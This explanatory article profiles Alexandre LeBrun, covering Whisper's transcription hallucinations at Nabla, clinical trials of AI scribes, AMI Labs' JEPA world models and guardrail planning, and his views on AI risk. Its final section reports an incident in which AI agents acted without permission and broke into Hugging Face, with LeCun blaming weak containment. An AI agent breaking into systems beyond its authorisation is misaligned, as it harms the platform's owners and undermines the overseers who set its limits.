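Nabla built its speech recognition on Whisper, a free model from OpenAI. In October 2024 the Associated Press published *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an investigation into text that Whisper had invented. Burke and Schellmann interviewed more than a dozen engineers and researchers. One had found made-up passages in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings, and another had found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts.

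The most systematic evidence came from a study led by Allison Koenecke of Cornell and Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia, which found 187 hallucinations in more than 13,000 short, clear audio clips. That rate, about 1.4 percent, is far below the engineers' figures, but a long recording is more likely to contain an error because it has much more speech than a clip. Nearly 40 percent of the hallucinations were harmful or concerning. Whisper added a killing to a sentence about a boy and an umbrella, and in another recording it made up a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". Hallucinations tended to appear around pauses, which matters in medicine because some patients, such as people with aphasia after a stroke, pause often.

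OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Burke and Schellmann reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using Nabla's tool, which had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits. Nabla also erased the audio, for what Raison called "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare a transcript with what the patient had said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said this made it impossible to catch errors.

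The investigation's examples of invented text came from Whisper itself, and it reported none in a Nabla note. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a newsletter on security in the health sector, pointed out that a model can behave quite differently after a company has trained it further. Raison and Humeau made this the main point of their reply, writing that Nabla had spent three years and $5 million on its own version of the model, training it on 7,000 hours of hand-annotated medical conversations. They added that the raw transcript never goes into the patient's record, and that hallucination had "never been reported as a significant issue" in 9 million encounters. That last claim is weak evidence, because doctors can only report errors they notice.

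Nabla then ran its model on the 187 clips on which Whisper had failed. Raison and Humeau report in *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine* that reviewers went through the output three times and found no hallucinations. This is good evidence that the extra training fixed those particular failures. The test couldn't show much about how often Nabla's model makes mistakes of its own, because the clips were selected for a different model's failures. Even if the 187 clips had been chosen at random, finding no hallucinations would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.6 percent, slightly higher than Whisper's. A better test would use a large random sample of real consultations.

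That would require recordings, and Nabla had a reasonable case for not keeping them. It argued that storing every consultation would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, and it let clinicians save the audio of a visit if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed. Some patients object to sharing such recordings, including Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, who told the Associated Press that she had refused to let a different health network share the audio of a child's appointment with technology companies. Keeping a small sample for outside auditors, with consent, would have answered much of Saunders's criticism.

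### Independent trials

The best independent evidence on Nabla comes from a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. Lukac and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual methods for two months from November 2024. Nabla, LeBrun's third company, was competing with DAX's maker, Nuance, which had bought his first company, VirtuOz, in 2013 and now belongs to Microsoft.

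Nabla's users cut the time they spent on each note by 9.5 percent relative to the control group (95 percent confidence interval, 1.8 to 17.2 percent), while DAX made no significant difference. In absolute terms, Nabla saved only 23 seconds a note, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, that is less than eight minutes, while Nabla had advertised savings of up to two hours.

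Doctors in the Nabla group used the tool in only 29.5 percent of visits, which probably reduced the measured effect. If all the time saved came from those visits, the saving would average about 78 seconds for each one, but doctors may have chosen to use Nabla in visits where they expected it to help most.

The doctors' wellbeing may have improved too. Nabla's users scored 2.69 points better than the control group on a 40-point scale of burnout and working conditions. Their task load fell by 31.7 points on a 400-point scale, but the confidence interval just includes zero. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of 13 studies of ambient documentation, slightly overstates that reduction by calling it significant.

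The physicians reported "occasionally" seeing clinically significant inaccuracies with both products, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. These accuracy ratings come from surveys, so they have the same limitation as Nabla's own data. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* also acknowledges that the trial was short and took place at a single academic centre.

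In a smaller study at the University of Iowa, Van Tiem and colleagues examined how Nabla changed the work of 24 clinicians. The clinicians felt more present with their patients but thought the drafts had lost their clinical "voice", according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. Hospital wards and specialties with many procedures benefited less because their notes were already highly standardised.

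### LeBrun on the limits of LLMs

LeBrun saw notes as a first step. He told Pear Healthcare Playbook that AI should take over the half of clinicians' work that has little value, starting with clerical tasks and then clinical ones. It would help carry out a treatment and check how the patient was responding, but would not make the core medical decisions. When Nabla raised money in January 2024, it said it wanted to extend its support for clinicians to "medical decision support". That October, it told the Associated Press that doctors had to approve every note for now, but that this could change.

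In the Pear Healthcare Playbook interview, LeBrun said that "being wrong 1% of the time is not possible in healthcare". Around the same time, he told NPR that Nabla's reports were right 99 percent of the time. The two statements are compatible only if doctors catch the remaining mistakes. An error rate that is tolerable in a draft becomes dangerous when software acts alone, because no doctor checks its decisions first.

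As an example, LeBrun recalled that GPT-3 had seemed very credible for about five minutes before it advised suicide out of nowhere. He said such a failure would be unacceptable even once in a million times. Doctors would also fail so strict a standard, but software repeats its mistakes on a huge scale. At 40 million encounters a year, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 40 times. LeBrun also worried that companies would be tempted to release a system too early because it is usually right.

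By December 2025, LeBrun was arguing that medicine needed another kind of model alongside LLMs. Nabla's announcement of its partnership with AMI Labs listed hallucinations, "non-deterministic reasoning" and difficulty with continuous signals, such as a patient's vital signs, as obstacles to autonomous decisions. LeBrun said world models would "complement today's LLMs". He still thought LLMs suited some medical work. In Forbes' *Why Yann LeCun’s Startup Advanced Machine Intelligence Is Targeting Healthcare* the following month, he named note-taking, looking up information for clinicians and finding patterns in X-rays. He considered LLMs too inaccurate to be safe for other clinical uses, especially as agents without human oversight.

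The complaint about determinism is the weaker part of this argument. GPT-3 already gave consistent answers at zero temperature, and those answers could be wrong. Determinism helps a regulator test a system or an investigator reproduce a bad decision, but it doesn't make the decision correct. The case against autonomous LLMs depends mainly on how often they make serious mistakes, and Nabla's announcement included no error rates for current LLMs, world models or doctors.

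LeBrun also had commercial reasons to look beyond notes. Axios (2026) reported that medical scribe software was quickly becoming a commodity and that Nabla faced a better-funded rival, Abridge. He had a personal stake in the alternative too, because the same announcement named him chief executive of AMI Labs.

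## AMI Labs and the case for world models, since December 2025

On December 18, 2025, Nabla announced that LeBrun would step down as its chief executive to run AMI Labs. LeCun confirmed the appointment on LinkedIn the same day and said he would not be chief executive himself, according to Bort (2025), in *Yann LeCun confirms his new ‘world model’ startup, reportedly seeks $5B+ valuation*. LeCun had announced in November that he was leaving Meta after 12 years, and he became AMI's executive chairman. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* describes this division of roles as deliberate, because it left LeCun free to concentrate on research while LeBrun managed the company.

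LeBrun stayed at Nabla as chairman and chief AI scientist. Delphine Groll ran Nabla day to day while the board looked for a successor, and by July 2026 it had chosen Brian Manning, a former executive at Bamboo Health, according to HIT Consultant.

Sources disagree about whether LeBrun co-founded AMI. Starmus says he did, with LeCun. On its website, AMI Labs names seven founders: LeBrun, LeCun, Laurent Solly, Mike Rabbat, Min Lin, Pascale Fung and Saining Xie. But Nabla's announcement called only LeCun a founder, and Bort wrote that the company had "hired" LeBrun. Whoever counts as a founder, the research programme was clearly LeCun's. According to Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, LeCun described the startup as a continuation of work he had pursued for several years at FAIR and New York University.

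### Overlapping interests

The same announcement named Nabla as AMI's exclusive partner in healthcare AI, with first access to AMI's world models. According to Built In, Nabla got this access in exchange for supporting LeBrun's move. Nabla did not publish a price or say how long it would have access before other medical software companies.

LeBrun was therefore chairman of Nabla, the customer, and chief executive of AMI, its supplier. LeCun chaired AMI and had invested in Nabla. Cathay Innovation and HV Capital, two venture firms that had backed Nabla, later invested in AMI too. None of this is improper, and a company that already sells to hospitals is an obvious first partner for a laboratory that wants medical applications. But when Nabla calls world models "the next major shift" in healthcare AI, the endorsement comes from people who gain if AMI succeeds.

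LeBrun told Forbes that the prospect of using world models in healthcare was a big part of why he took the job, according to *Who’s behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ startup*.

### Money and progress

In December 2025, AMI wanted to raise about €500 million. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion, the largest seed round of any European startup up to then. The investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). They valued the company at $3.5 billion before their investment and about $4.5 billion after it. If all the money bought new shares, the investors own roughly 23 percent.

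According to Summify's summary of his Y Combinator interview, LeBrun said that building a model of this kind takes billions of euros, mostly for thousands of specialised chips. By that estimate, AMI will have to raise more. He also thought the main drawback of such a large seed round was the expectations it created, more than the share of the company the founders gave up.

The company has offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore. It lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as intended uses. This range fits poorly with LeBrun's advice to founders in the same interview to have a very large vision but start with an extremely narrow problem. AMI could answer that it is a research laboratory and that one general model should serve all these industries, but M's team had also hoped a single system could cover very different tasks.

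AMI has no product yet, and LeCun has indicated that one may take about five years, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch in *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. LeBrun gave no launch date in July 2026, when he was looking for partners in South Korea whose workplaces could provide practical experience for training. The text used to train LLMs was already on the internet, but data on what happens when a machine grips a part too hard usually has to come from a factory. LeCun made a similar case in Seoul in October, praising Korea's manufacturing and AI talent, according to Nam (2026) in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*.

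In June 2026 the French economy ministry added AMI to the Next40, its list of the country's 40 most innovative startups, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). In July LeCun told the BBC that the company would spend the rest of the year refining its model and hoped for industrial applications in 2027. In September Rabbat, who leads work on world models, said AMI was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reported.

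AMI promises to work with other researchers through "open publications and open source", which would be a stronger form of openness than Wit.ai's. So far it has delivered more on publications than on software. FutureSearch found theory papers from the spring of 2026 but no demonstrations and no weights, the learned numbers outsiders would need to run a model themselves.

FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI Labs' first public product, model or API is May 2028, with an 80 percent interval from March 2027 to January 2031. The width of that interval is more informative than the median. FutureSearch openly favours LLMs, and its timeline puts LeBrun's appointment in March 2026, three months after Nabla announced it.

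### How JEPA works

People use "world model" for several kinds of system. World Labs, a startup founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, makes a product that creates three-dimensional environments people can explore. LeCun uses the term for something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", as he said in a podcast quoted in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026). Such a model doesn't have to produce a picture.

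AMI's approach is based on JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), which LeCun proposed in 2022. An LLM can give every possible next word a probability because its vocabulary is a finite list. There is no such list for the next second of video, and much of what a camera records is unpredictable, such as the flicker of a lamp or the exact folds of a sleeve. A model trained to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on details that don't matter.

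JEPA predicts a summary instead. An encoder *E* turns an observation *x*, such as a video frame, into a representation *s*, a list of numbers that should capture what is important about the scene. A predictor *P* then takes the current representation and a proposed action *a* and estimates the next representation:

*s*ₜ = *E*(*x*ₜ)

*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = *P*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Once the next frame arrives, the encoder processes that too, and training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the estimate and the result:

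error = ‖*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ − *E*(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖²

If the encoder gave every scene the same representation, the prediction error would be zero, but the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it is to add a penalty when the representations of different scenes vary too little.

### Planning with guardrails

A trained model of this kind can test actions before a machine carries them out. Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup of hot coffee across a table where someone is resting a hand. A guardrail requires the cup to stay at least 10 centimetres from any hand. The planner proposes three sequences of movements, and the model predicts the result of each.

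The straight route takes two seconds but brings the cup within 4 centimetres of the hand. A curved route takes three seconds and stays 15 centimetres away, and a route around the far edge takes six seconds and stays 40 centimetres away. The planner rejects the straight route, then picks the curved one because it is the faster of the other two. After the first small movement, the robot can look again and replan in case the hand has moved.

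This could make a machine safer because the rule applies to every plan, however useful. Training an LLM to behave well makes harmful actions less likely, but doesn't by itself check each action against a fixed limit. An investigator could also look up which outcome the robot predicted and which rule it applied. Nabla hopes for similar benefits in medicine, where a system might simulate how a patient would respond to several treatments before recommending one. It wants to be the first to offer autonomous systems that the FDA, the US drug and medical device regulator, could certify.

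However, the check is reliable only if the prediction is accurate. If the model expects the hand to stay still and the person reaches for the sugar, the curved route may not be safe. JEPA's main advantage, that its encoder learns to ignore unpredictable details, could make this worse, because the encoder may also ignore a sudden movement of the hand. The representation also doesn't give the distance to the hand explicitly, so engineers have to build another component to extract it, and that component can make mistakes too.

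Searching through many plans can also turn a small average error in the model into a large error in the plan the machine follows. If the model wrongly passes one in every 1,000 unsafe plans, a planner that considers 10,000 unsafe shortcuts will find about ten that look acceptable. It may well choose one of them because shortcuts are fast.

The guardrail may also be incomplete. A rule about hands doesn't protect a child's face at the edge of the table, and listing every outcome a treatment must avoid is much harder in a hospital. Even a perfect world model would not solve this, because the system could correctly predict a harmful outcome and still allow it if nobody had thought to forbid it.

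Engineers can also put checks around LLMs, as Nabla does with its draft notes. AMI wants to add a reliable forecast of physical consequences for those checks to use.

### Evidence from robots

The clearest published evidence that JEPA can support planning comes from V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, while LeCun still worked there. The researchers first trained it on a huge amount of unlabeled internet video. They then used a small amount of robot data to make V-JEPA 2-AC, a version that takes actions into account.

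The researchers tested this version on Franka robot arms, a common research model, in two laboratories. The system received a picture of the desired result, such as an object in a new place, and planned movements to reach it. According to the summary in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025), it could pick up and place objects even though the researchers had not trained it for the task or collected any data from the robots in those laboratories.

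This is good evidence for part of LeBrun's case, because the model applied what it had learned from video to robots in unfamiliar rooms. But moving an object on a laboratory table is a short task with few ways to hurt anyone. It shows that the planner can reach a goal, and is much weaker evidence that it can obey a safety limit while people walk past.

Preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported JEPA's choice of what to predict but showed that current models remained brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Brittleness is a serious weakness for planning with guardrails because a robot most needs accurate predictions in unusual situations.

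### LeBrun's argument and ARC-AGI-3

LeBrun does not want to replace LLMs. In the Y Combinator interview, he said they were very well suited to language, mathematics and programming, which all consist of sequences of separate symbols. He expects world models to do better on problems with noisy, continuous data and consequences that unfold over a long time. Such problems are common in hospitals, factories and homes.

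He compared an LLM to someone who has read a lot but never experienced the world, and so lacks common sense and copes badly with new situations. In July he similarly compared AI in healthcare to a doctor without practical training. CNIL, France's data protection authority, describes much the same limitation in *From language models to world models*, writing that LLMs can explain how to drive a car without properly understanding gravity or friction.

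Robots are LeBrun's main example. He argued that their hardware is impressive but that they mostly follow fixed routines, and that in videos they break things while dancing or perform karate moves that could injure bystanders. He considered the current LLM-derived models for controlling robots slow, inaccurate and too expensive to run continuously. He expected world models to cost about as much to train as LLMs but less to run, because they might need fewer parameters.

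The claim about new situations has become harder to defend. The ARC-AGI-3 test places an AI agent in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, and the agent has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the environment behaves and plan its actions. When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that by September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent on the standard setup.

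These systems can evidently learn the rules of a new environment and plan within it, which is much of what AMI wants from a world model. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores suggests that part of its difficulty was keeping track of earlier reasoning. AMI lists persistent memory as one of its four aims, but here changing the software around an LLM was enough to produce a nearly perfect score.

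ARC-AGI-3 does not settle the argument about the physical world, though. Its environments are simple games on a coloured grid, and nothing changes until the model makes a move. A robot has to judge weight and friction from imperfect sensors, and it has to act in time, for example to catch a falling cup. Its mistakes can also hurt people, unlike a lost game. In LeBrun's terms, ARC-AGI-3 is still a problem of separate symbols, the kind he expects LLMs to handle well.

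A fairer test would have world models and LLMs control the same robots in unfamiliar kitchens or workshops, and would count accidents as well as completed tasks. AMI has not released a model that outsiders could enter in such a test. FutureSearch gives a 15 percent chance that a world model will beat leading LLMs on any recognised benchmark before 2028. But LeBrun sees the two as complementary, so AMI has little reason to seek a direct comparison.

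LeBrun takes a narrower position than LeCun, who argues that scaling up LLMs will not lead to human-level AI. Summify's summary reports that LeBrun called world models essential to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. But in July 2026 he said he avoids the terms AGI and "superintelligence" because neither has a useful definition, according to *AMI Labs CEO Alexandre LeBrun avoids terms like AGI and superintelligence* (2026). Both accounts are automatic summaries, so the software may have introduced the contradiction.

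### Views on AI risk

LeBrun's known comments on safety are about mistakes made by machines in use, mainly in medicine and robotics. He has no known public statements on human extinction, AI regulation or slowing AI development, although he may have discussed these subjects in less prominent interviews. Nabla's interest in FDA certification suggests he accepts outside approval for medical products, but it doesn't show what he thinks about laws for the most powerful general models.

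LeCun has been much more outspoken. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the text the phrase refers to recent incidents in which AI agents acted without permission. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed containment. Park (2026), in a Korean report for iNews24, wrote that on October 12 LeCun also rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that with proper safety standards it was safer than building jets.

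These are LeCun's opinions, and LeBrun's decision to work with him does not show that he shares them. LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face attack, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", is relevant to AMI's own design. A planner built on a world model would also do what its goal and guardrails specify, so it could cause similar trouble if its designers left out an important rule.
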